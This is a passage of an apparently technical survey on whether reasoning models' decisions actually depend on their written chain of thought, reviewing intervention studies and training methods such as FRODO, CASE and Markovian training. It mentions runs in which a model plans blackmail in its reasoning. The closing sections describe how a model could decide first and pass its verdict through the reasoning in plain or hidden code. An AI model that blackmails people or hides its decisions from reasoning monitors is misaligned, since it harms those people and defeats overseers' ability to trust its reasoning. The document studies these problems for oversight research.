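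The result for plans is partly due to selection. It covers only runs in which the plan never reappeared, and a model that never plans blackmail in its reasoning will seldom commit it. Some of these runs may have avoided blackmail for reasons other than the plan's removal, so the effect of removing the plan may be smaller than the comparison suggests.

### Recovery after a disturbance

Reasoning models often check and correct themselves as they write long texts, so they have many chances to recover from an edit. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disturbed the reasoning of nine open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and logic problems that every model had already solved. They interrupted the reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, made one of seven changes, and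 sampled eight continuations.

The changes included an incorrect step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the start of reasoning about another topic. In most conditions, at least five of the eight continuations still reached the correct answer on almost every problem. Recovery was somewhat worse after early changes and for the smallest model. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five incorrect steps in a row, with room to reason after each.

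The models often recovered by expressing doubt. After the Wikipedia paragraph, one model wrote that the text was about slavery and the Civil War but its problem was about a two-digit number. In undisturbed reasoning, 15% of sentences expressed doubt. That share rose sharply after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Paraphrasing, by contrast, removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only 8% of sentences. It also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. Lanham and colleagues had found no such drop in accuracy, but their model wrote about four sentences per question and wasn't trained for long, self-correcting reasoning.

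Von Recum and colleagues tested whether doubt helps by adding the word "Wait" after each change to the reasoning on the logic problems. Adding it raised the share of problems with mostly correct continuations by 21 percentage points when the change was unrelated reasoning inserted early, but by at most 3 points when the change was a paraphrase. A lack of doubt may therefore not be the only reason paraphrasing did harm.

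High accuracy after a disturbance doesn't show that the decision doesn't depend on the reasoning. The models recovered by writing more reasoning, and the answer may have depended entirely on that new text. The Wikipedia paragraph made QwQ-32B's reasoning 167% longer on average, which can't be seen from the final answers alone.

Recovery also depended more on the model that continued the reasoning than on the text it was given. Researchers swapped models after the disturbance, and QwQ-32B recovered on 97% of problems when continuing the smallest model's reasoning. The smallest model recovered on 67% when continuing QwQ-32B's reasoning and 65% when continuing its own. Every model had solved these problems before, so a capable one could work out the answer again from the question.

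### Acting first and explaining afterwards

Wrong reasoning has a much larger effect if the model can't continue reasoning before it decides. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* tested a driving model that receives camera images and writes reasoning before it chooses a direction. Its F1 score, which counts both missed and false predictions, was 72.14%. The score fell to 11.84% when the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with a fixed text that didn't match the scene, and to 16.80% when they kept the reasoning but randomly inverted its direction words.

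The paper interprets the second result as evidence that the model follows the conclusion of its reasoning rather than surface wording. But the direction words state that conclusion, so the test can't distinguish a model that follows the argument from one that copies the word "left". Garcia's answer lines raise the same problem.

On a second task, where the model had to plot a path to a target, the mismatched reasoning only raised the average error from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. One possible reason is that a whole path is harder to put into a sentence than a direction.

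The paper also measures how much the reasoning and the image contribute to the probability of the correct decision, y*. Let r₀ be padding of the same length as the reasoning, and x₀ the input with a black image. Then:

reasoning contribution = log p(y* | x, r) − log p(y* | x, r₀)

visual contribution = log p(y* | x) − log p(y* | x₀)

For navigation, the average reasoning contribution was 1.81 and the visual contribution 0.25. If the logarithms are natural, the reasoning made the correct decision about six times as probable. For path planning, the reasoning contribution was only 0.09.

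A low visual contribution doesn't necessarily mean the image had little influence. The formula doesn't specify what happens to the reasoning when the image is blacked out. If the original reasoning stays in place, it may still describe the road, and the model can use that description instead of the image.

The researchers trained another version of the model to choose the action first and explain it afterwards. It scored 74.50%, compared with 72.14% for the version that reasoned first and 73.49% for a version without reasoning. The visual contribution rose from 0.25 to 1.27. The results table lists a reasoning contribution of zero, but according to the paper, "not applicable" is more accurate, because the explanation doesn't exist yet when the model acts.

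The paper notes that the two versions differ in their training as well as in the order of generation, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of order. A model trained on an equal mixture of both orders gives better evidence, because the same parameters can produce either. It scored 71.71% when it reasoned first and 74.04% when it acted first. Its reasoning contribution was 0.31, compared with 1.81 for the model trained only to reason first, so training strongly affects how much the decision stage uses the reasoning.

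A robot-control model also succeeded more often when it acted first (69.2% of tasks) than when it reasoned first (67.1%). Two general video models, which the researchers prompted but did not retrain, gained 1 to 4 points on each of three benchmarks from answering first. But these tasks depend largely on perception, and the driving and robot tasks are short. Yu and colleagues found that answering first can greatly reduce accuracy on problems that need several steps of calculation.

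The replacement test shows that the driving model depends heavily on its reasoning when it reasons first. The act-first results show that the model can choose a direction without written reasoning, but they don't show that it ignores its reasoning when it reasons first.

### Unchanged decisions and back-up routes

A decision may have depended on the reasoning even if it stays the same when the reasoning is removed, because the model can then get the same answer directly from the input. Similarly, a hospital's lights may stay on when its mains supply is cut because a generator takes over, even though the mains were powering them before.

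Suppose Model E follows the verdict in its reasoning and decides from the application only if the reasoning contains no verdict. Model F always decides from the application. Both models normally write favourable reasoning about the strong application x and unfavourable reasoning about the weak application x′.

| What the decision stage receives | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| x with favourable reasoning | Approves | Approves |
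| x with dots | Approves | Approves |
| x′ with unfavourable reasoning | Declines | Declines |
| x′ with dots | Declines | Declines |
| x with unfavourable reasoning | Declines | Approves |
| x′ with favourable reasoning | Approves | Declines |

Replacing the reasoning with dots changes no decisions for either model, although Model E normally takes its decision from the reasoning. The models differ in the last two rows because there the reasoning and the application point to different decisions. After a null result, an experimenter should therefore find out what the model decides without reasoning, then paste in reasoning that supports a different decision.

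The real results show the same pattern. On ARC Easy, the model tested by Lanham and colleagues was right 96% of the time without reasoning, so truncating the reasoning was unlikely to change its answers. On Cox and colleagues' anachronism task, removing the reasoning changed far fewer answers than reversing it. Garcia recommends checking that a model does much better with its reasoning than with the question alone before drawing conclusions from a null result.

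A conflict between the reasoning and the input can itself activate the back-up route. Suppose Model G bases its decision on its reasoning unless the reasoning conflicts with the application, in which case it decides from the application directly. Model G gives the same decisions as Model F in every row of the table. By the definition used here, its decision on these two applications doesn't depend on the reasoning, because p(y | x, r) is the same for every r. In normal runs, however, Model G's decision comes from the reasoning.

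One way to separate Models F and G is to use borderline applications, for which the model might plausibly write either kind of reasoning and neither kind clashes with the application. Model G's decision then changes with the reasoning, while Model F's still does not. On-policy text helps because it is less likely to look out of place. The result may not carry over to clear-cut applications.

For clear-cut applications, researchers have to intervene inside the network. They could block the decision tokens from attending to the application and remove all information about it, except the written verdict, from the hidden states at the reasoning positions. Model G could then still decide from its reasoning, while Model F would no longer have the application to judge. But a model that normally judges the application and uses its reasoning only as a back-up would also pass this test. Changing only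 the hidden states that carry the verdict might reveal more, if the change doesn't activate the back-up.

This difference matters if a bank wants to know where a model's verdicts normally come from, but not if it wants to correct decisions on clear-cut applications by editing the reasoning, which will fail with both Model F and Model G.

### What a large effect shows

If replacing r with r′ changes the decision, then p(y | x, r) differs from p(y | x, r′), so the decision stage depends on at least some part of the reasoning. This rules out Models F and G for that input. The change doesn't show which part of the text mattered or whether the decision originally came from the reasoning.

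The driving model might identify the left turn from the image, write "left" in its reasoning, and then copy that word when it chooses a direction, much as the refund model might settle on a refusal and then read it back from its own reasoning. Or it might work out the direction while reasoning. Wrong reasoning would cause a collapse in either case. The version trained without reasoning scored slightly higher, so the image contains enough information for most of these decisions, but this doesn't show which process the reasoning version used.

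A large effect may also come from text that the model would almost never write. In that case, as with Model B, the effect measures how much the reasoning could change the decision rather than how much it does in normal runs.

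## Making the decision depend on the reasoning

Training largely determines how much a model's decision depends on its reasoning, but the usual training methods aren't designed to control this. They reward probable text or correct answers, and a model can produce both without using the reasoning it has written. Researchers have therefore tried to create the dependence, some by changing the training data and others by limiting what the decision stage can read.

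### What a model gains by reading its reasoning

Developers often train a model on texts that contain an input x, reasoning r and a decision y, adjusting the parameters to make those texts more probable. The loss for one text is:

−log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r)

Only the second term trains the decision stage. Its lowest possible average over the training data is H(Y | X, R) for a model that uses both the input and the reasoning, and H(Y | X) for a model that does not use the reasoning. The difference is the conditional mutual information I(Y; R | X), computed over the training data instead of the model's own runs. This is the most that an ideal predictor could reduce this term, on average, by using r.

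If every input in the data has one correct decision, as in mathematics, that gain is zero. But a real network often can't work out the answer from the input within its limited number of layers, while it can easily copy the answer from the last line of a worked solution. Training therefore encourages it to use the reasoning when the problem is hard, but not when the problem is easy.

A similar failure, known as *posterior collapse*, occurs in variational autoencoders. In these models, an encoder compresses a text t into a code z, and a decoder reconstructs the text from the code. Training maximises:

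E[log p(t | z)] − KL(q(z | t) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's codes q(z | t) move away from a fixed distribution p(z), so putting information about the text into the code increases the penalty. Many decoders also use the words they have already reconstructed. If a decoder can predict the next word well enough from those, the model scores best on the objective when the encoder produces the same distribution of codes for every text and the decoder ignores them.

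In a reasoning model, r corresponds to the autoencoder's code and x to the earlier words. The comparison is imperfect because likelihood training doesn't penalize a model for using r. An autoencoder can improve its training objective by ignoring its code, but a language model that ignores its reasoning may only do equally well. Some methods, such as the conditional information bottleneck, do add a penalty on reasoning tokens.

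Wang, Alazali and Zhong trained small transformers on arithmetic. On clean lines such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, either expression gives the last number, so the loss doesn't favor using one over the other. The models learned to use the middle expression. The researchers attribute this to a preference for simple rules, because the middle expression requires one operation and the first requires two.

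To test this explanation, the researchers lengthened the first expression to three operations and left one operation in the middle expression. It then took more corrupted middle numbers before the models began to skip them. The researchers also swapped the positions of the two expressions and found that complexity, not position, determined which one the models used.

The preference for the middle expression can fade as training continues. In one run, the first expression contained a random number in 1% of lines and the middle expression in 10%, so the first was more reliable. The model began by using the middle expression. In a second phase, whenever the two expressions disagreed, it spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 possible answers. By the end, it computed the answer from the first expression alone. When both error rates were 10%, the model stayed in the second phase. When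 the middle expression had fewer errors than the first, the model kept using the middle expression.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong suggest that prolonged supervised training on reasoning may make models less faithful. Their networks had only three layers, so this is a long extrapolation, but the same incentive to bypass the reasoning could arise in large models. Researchers commonly build training sets by sampling solutions from a model and keeping those that reach the right answer. Some of these solutions will contain wrong steps, and in those cases the question predicts the answer better than the steps do.

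### Rewarding correct decisions

Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning. The model writes its own reasoning and decision, and a program gives the decision a reward R(y), for example one point if it is correct. Training follows the gradient of the average reward J:

∇J = E[R(y) (∇log p(r | x) + ∇log p(y | x, r))]

The two terms in the inner brackets come from the two factors of the output distribution. The first makes reasoning more probable if a rewarded decision followed it, and the second makes the rewarded decision more probable after that reasoning. Neither term compares the decision with the one the model would have made after different reasoning.

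Suppose approval is the correct decision in the refund case. The model approves in 31% of runs, so its average reward is 0.31. It can raise this to 1 either by always writing r₂ (the fault) and then approving, or by approving the refund regardless of the reasoning it writes. Both solutions earn the same reward, but the decision can still depend on the reasoning only in the first.

If the decision stage already ignores the reasoning, the reward can train only the decision stage, which learns from the input. The average reward is the same after every r, so the first term of the gradient, which would train the reasoning stage, averages to E[R(y)] × E[∇log p(r | x)]. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all reasoning texts always add up to one.

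But if a model can't find the answer without its reasoning, ignoring the reasoning lowers its reward. Outcome rewards should therefore make the model depend more on its reasoning when problems are difficult. The comparison of training methods by Fu, Bao and colleagues is broadly consistent with this. They tested each reasoning model on six mathematics and logic tasks and counted how often it behaved as a causal chain, meaning that corrupting its reasoning significantly lowered its accuracy but a misleading hint did not.

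| Model | Main training method | Causal chains |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Outcome rewards | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Outcome rewards and imitation | 5 of 6 |
| Three smaller models based on DeepSeek-R1 | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1's output | 3 of 6 each |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction following | 3 of 6 |

One of the three imitators started from the same base model as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Imitation made it more accurate than that model (84% against 76%) but did not give it more causal chains. Fu, Bao and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards matter more than whether a model writes a long "thinking" text. They also trained smaller models with outcome rewards and report that the causal structure improved during training.

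But a difference of two tasks out of six is small, and a model can get the label even when corrupting its reasoning leaves most of its answers unchanged. DeepSeek-R1 got it on MATH500, a set of competition problems, although corrupting its reasoning steps lowered its accuracy only from 96.2% to 85.8%.

The researchers also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. They measured how far corrupted reasoning lowered accuracy, as a share of the largest possible fall. The average was 39.9% for the base model, 32.4% after supervised training on instructions, and 30.1% after further training on human preferences. For wrong hints, the averages were 36.9%, 39.4% and 19.7%. So preference training made the model less sensitive to hints without making it more sensitive to its reasoning. These averages are unreliable because the three models were right only about 30% of the time. On addition, wrong hints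 eliminated all of the base model's correct answers, but the effect wasn't statistically significant, presumably because there were so few correct answers to begin with.

### Training on reasoning that leads elsewhere

Developers can make the answer depend more on the reasoning by training on examples that pair the same question with different reasoning and different answers. Paul and colleagues do this in FRODO, a method that uses two small models. One writes the reasoning, and the other takes the question and that reasoning and produces the answer.

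For each question x, larger models supplied reasoning r that supports the correct answer y, and counterfactual reasoning r′ that leads to a different answer y′. The answering model is trained on both pairs. Leaving out the weights on the two terms, its loss includes:

−log p(y | x, r) − log p(y′ | x, r′)

The question alone no longer determines the answer. If the two kinds of example are equally common, a model that ignores the reasoning can do no better than assign each answer a probability of one half, which gives a loss of one bit per example. A model that uses the reasoning can reduce the loss to zero. In the training data, I(Y; R | X) has risen from zero to one bit.

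FRODO also compares the score h that the model gives to the correct answer after each kind of reasoning. As the text describes it, this term of the loss should be:

max(0, 1 − [h(x, r, y) − h(x, r′, y)])

The loss falls to zero once the correct answer scores at least one point higher after the correct reasoning than after the counterfactual reasoning. The printed formula has the opposite sign in front of the difference, which would train the model to narrow the gap, so the sign is probably a misprint.

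To test the trained models, Paul and colleagues gave them counterfactual reasoning written by GPT-4 and measured how far accuracy fell. On the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model fell by 39.9 points after training with FRODO and by 32.2 points after training on reasoning in the usual way. When FRODO training left out the counterfactual examples, the fall was 34.6 points, so those examples accounted for much of the difference. On QuaRel, a set of questions about how quantities such as speed and friction are related, FRODO increased the fall by less, from 29.2 to 31.2 points.

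The method also raised a 770-million-parameter model's accuracy on StrategyQA from 63.6% to 68.4%. But the answering model still reads the question, so it can answer without relying on the reasoning.

A model can also still copy the answer from the reasoning. Paul and colleagues noticed that the reasoning supplied for multiple-choice questions often contained the answer, and that models trained in the usual way learned to copy it. Counterfactual examples don't discourage this. If r′ states y′ in its last line, a model can get every such example right by reading only that line.

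### Hiding the question from the decision stage

Wang, Yao and colleagues, who define faithfulness as full mediation, use similar counterfactual examples in *CASE* and add two other kinds. In one, they append a sentence such as "An MIT professor believes the answer is C", where C is a wrong option, but keep the original reasoning and answer. In the other, they remove the question. If x_h is the question with the misleading sentence and ∅ stands for a missing question, the loss has four parts:

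- main loss: −log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r)
- counterfactual reasoning: −log p(y′ | x, r′)
- misleading question: −log p(y | x_h, r)
- missing question: −log p(y | ∅, r)

Training minimises their sum. Only the main loss trains the reasoning stage, so the model doesn't learn to write counterfactual reasoning itself. The last two parts train it to give the answer that the reasoning supports even when the question is misleading or absent.

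Training can't guarantee that the model will ignore the question while answering, so *CASE* also blocks access to it. Attention gives every earlier position a score, exponentiates the scores and rescales them into weights that add up to one. For each answer token, *CASE* sets the scores of the question's positions to minus infinity in every layer, which makes their weights exactly zero. The answer tokens can still attend to the reasoning tokens, which can themselves attend to the question.

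The researchers tested the training and the mask separately. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy. The last three columns show the share of answers that changed when they replaced the reasoning with dots (the filler score), replaced it with counterfactual reasoning, or kept the reasoning but changed the question (the direct effect).

| | Accuracy | Reasoning replaced with dots | Counterfactual reasoning | Question changed |
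|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 0.042 | 0.962 | 0.358 |
| Training only | 94.6% | 0.078 | 0.994 | 0.230 |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 0.610 | 0.968 | 0.018 |
| Both | 94.4% | 0.636 | 0.976 | 0.002 |

The mask alone produces nearly all of the change in the filler score and most of the change in the direct effect. Part of this follows from the mask's design. With the mask on and dots in place of the reasoning, the answer tokens can read little except the answer options, which *CASE* leaves visible. A model that guessed among four options would change its answer about 75% of the time, so a filler score of 0.610 isn't surprising. The mask also hides the question from the answer tokens, so changing the question should rarely change the answer.

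Before any special training or masking, the model followed counterfactual reasoning on 96% of questions. Like Model E in the loan example, it followed its reasoning when it had some and answered from the question when it didn't. The mask mainly removed its ability to answer from the question.

Wang, Yao and colleagues report that *CASE* beats the strongest alternative by an average of 37% on a combined faithfulness score, with about the same accuracy. But that score includes the filler score and the direct effect, both of which the mask changes by design.

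Training without the mask lowered the filler score in eight of the twelve combinations of model and task, which means that the trained models more often gave the same answer when dots replaced their reasoning. For Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, the score fell from 0.542 to 0.044. The training may have taught the models more about this kind of question, or taught them to give a properly formatted answer after a row of dots. In either case, a model can learn to follow the reasoning it is given and also become better at answering without it.

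### Hidden states behind the mask

On StrategyQA, where *CASE* raised the direct effect instead of lowering it, the researchers hid only 80% of each question to keep the statement visible. They also varied this share for the trained Llama model. Changing the question changed 22.6% of the model's answers when nothing was hidden and 65% when the whole question was hidden.

That second figure is hard to explain if only the words of the reasoning affect the answer. The answer tokens couldn't attend to either version of the question, and the reasoning text was the same for both. If the words alone determined the probability of "true", the two answers would be independent draws from the same distribution, and on a true-or-false question two such draws differ at most half the time on average. The excess over half suggests that the hidden states at the reasoning positions carried information about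 the changed question, although outputs that were neither "true" nor "false" could also have raised the figure.

The mask leaves those states in place. Deleting the question before the model answers removes this route too, because the network must then recompute those states from the remaining text. Only deletion ensures that nothing in the question reaches the decision except through the written reasoning.

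Wang, Yao and colleagues compared masking with deletion and prefer masking because it preserves the original states. Accuracy was 94.4% with masking and 93.8% with deletion on ARC-Easy, and 86.8% and 85.6% on the harder ARC-Challenge. With 500 test questions, these differences are three and six questions, which is weak evidence that preserving the states helps.

Deletion also gave a higher direct effect on ARC-Easy, 0.202 compared with 0.002. This effect can't all be information leaking from the question, because a decision stage that never receives the question can't respond to a change in it. Random sampling and answer options that changed along with the question may each account for some of the difference.

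### Training with the question removed

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, delete the question during training as well. The model reads x and writes r, up to a limit of 50 to 150 tokens on most tasks. The same network then predicts the answer from r alone. In a Markovian process, the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the reasoning.

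The reward is the improvement in the log-probability of the correct answer y* over the original model:

R = ln p(y* | r) − ln p₀(y* | r₀)

Here p₀ is the model before training and r₀ is the reasoning it writes for the same question. The trained parameters affect both the reasoning and the first term of the reward, so the gradient has two parts:

∇E[R] = E[R ∇ln p(r | x) + ∇ln p(y* | r)]

The first part trains the reasoning stage and the second trains the decision stage. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, x doesn't appear in the decision stage. A decision stage that ignored r would have to give the same probabilities for every question in the data set, and would get a low reward on most of them. The formula still has no separate term for dependence, but the model can't do well unless its decisions depend on r.

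The researchers started from Llama 3.1 8B and also trained an unrestricted version, which could read the question when it answered.

| Task | Before training | Question removed | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
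| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Removing the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average. The drop was largest on MMLU, perhaps because it is hard to fit everything relevant about a long question and its options into 150 tokens. The gains over the untrained model probably include some improvement in formatting, since the untrained model's 21.4% on MMLU is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

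The gap on GSM8K may be partly due to the training algorithm. When Viteri and colleagues left out the part of the gradient that trains the decision stage directly, accuracy rose from 57.1% to 62.2%, about a point below the unrestricted version. The same change lowered accuracy on the other four tasks.

Training also changed what the model wrote. Given fifteen numbers to add, the original model listed them all and stated a wrong total. The trained model kept a running sum, which made each step easy to check.

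To test how much the answers relied on this text, the researchers deleted tokens, replaced characters or digits, and cut off the beginning or end. They then compared how much accuracy the Markovian model and the unrestricted version lost. Averaged over all types of damage, the Markovian model lost 25.0 points more on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 more on SVAMP, 5.3 more on GSM8K and 4.4 more on MMLU. When only digits were changed, the two models lost almost the same amount.

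As with the mask, much of this is expected, because the unrestricted model could still use the intact question after its reasoning was damaged, while the Markovian model had only the damaged reasoning. The comparison shows that the bottleneck prevented the Markovian model from falling back on the question, but it does not show how much the unrestricted model relied on its reasoning when that reasoning was undamaged.

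On the addition task, the Markovian model lost 1.5 points less than the unrestricted one. Replacing 20% of the characters in the reasoning turned about half of the correct answers wrong in both models. So the unrestricted model relied on its reasoning just as heavily without a bottleneck, probably because it couldn't add fifteen numbers in one step. Outcome rewards were enough to create the dependence on this task, as we would expect from the training argument when a model can't solve a problem directly.

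### Passing the reasoning to a separate program

A stricter approach takes the decision away from the language model. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues had a model translate each question into a formal language or computer code, which a separate program then ran. In the refund case, the reasoning might be a short program that sets the order's age to 40 days and the limit to 30, and declines the refund if the age exceeds the limit.

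The program that runs the code, often called a solver, doesn't receive the customer's message or the model's hidden states, and it has no stored knowledge about refunds. If it is deterministic, p(y | r) is 1 for one decision and 0 for every other, so full mediation holds exactly. Anyone can change 40 to 20 and run the code again to see whether the decision changes, without wondering how a language model would respond to unnatural text.

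This guarantee covers only what the solver does. A solver can compare two dates, but it can't determine whether a customer's account of a fault is believable. The language model has to make that judgement while it writes the code, perhaps by setting a variable called "believable" to false. Anyone can then inspect the whole final calculation, but the model has already made the judgement that determined the result. Viteri and colleagues kept the reasoning in ordinary language so that their method could cover a wider range of tasks, which made the decision stage harder to check.

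### A verdict passed through the bottleneck

Every method that restricts the decision stage still lets the reasoning stage read the whole input, so the model can decide first and put its verdict into the reasoning. In a solver pipeline, the code might just print "decline". In a Markovian model, the reasoning might be "This request should be declined." In both cases the decision depends entirely on r, even though r contains no reasons.

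Limiting the length of the reasoning may stop a model from copying a long document into it, but it can't stop the model from including a one-letter answer. Choosing among four options takes only two bits, while 50 tokens from a 100,000-token vocabulary can carry up to about 830 bits, or 16.6 bits per token.

The reasoning can also contain the verdict in disguise. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with Their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2021) raises this problem for systems in which one component selects a few words from a text and another classifies the text using only those words. The first component may already have classified the text and chosen words that signal the result. For instance, it could select a comma from every favourable review and a full stop from every unfavourable one. The selected words would still look like a faithful explanation, because they fully determine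 the classification.

Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that their model could compute the answer while reading the question and then write reasoning to go with it. They give several reasons to think this is unlikely, including that hard problems take more computation than the model can do while reading. That argument is convincing for the sum of fifteen numbers, which the untrained model almost never got right, but less so for easy science questions, and it will apply to fewer problems as models improve. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what Claude Opus 4.5 can solve without written reasoning suggests how much a stronger model could decide in advance.

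Their second reason is a penalty on reasoning that the original model would have been unlikely to write, equal to 0.1 times the KL divergence between the trained and original models' distributions over reasoning texts. This penalizes elaborate codes heavily but simple ones only slightly. Suppose the original model begins half of its texts with "First" and half with "Let's see", and the trained model learns to use "First" for refusals and "Let's see" for approvals. The divergence is ln 2, or 0.69, so the penalty is 0.07. If the two decisions were otherwise equally likely, this code could raise the log-probability of the correct one by 0.69. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the method rescales its rewards during training, but the penalty doesn't obviously rule out such a code.

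The best evidence against a private code comes from other models. As training progressed, Llama's reasoning on GSM8K also became more helpful to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 in predicting the answer. A code that only Llama understood would not have helped them, and Viteri and colleagues argue that GPT-2, which is small and old, couldn't decode a sophisticated hidden message. But an openly stated answer would help GPT-2 as much as any other model, so the test can't distinguish reasoning that leads to an answer from reasoning that only states one.

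For the same reason, ordinary Markovian training gives a model little incentive to hide its verdict in a code. Stating the answer in plain words is easier and earns the same reward. The incentive grows if developers delete or penalise explicit answers in the reasoning. Training the two stages separately would make a code harder to learn, and a fixed solver can't learn one at all. But the reasoning stage could still choose its premises to fit a decision it has already made.

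Even a perfect bottleneck would not remove the loan model's bias, which was to write unfavourable reasoning more often about applicants from poor districts. Someone could detect that bias only by changing the applicant's address and letting the model write its reasoning again.
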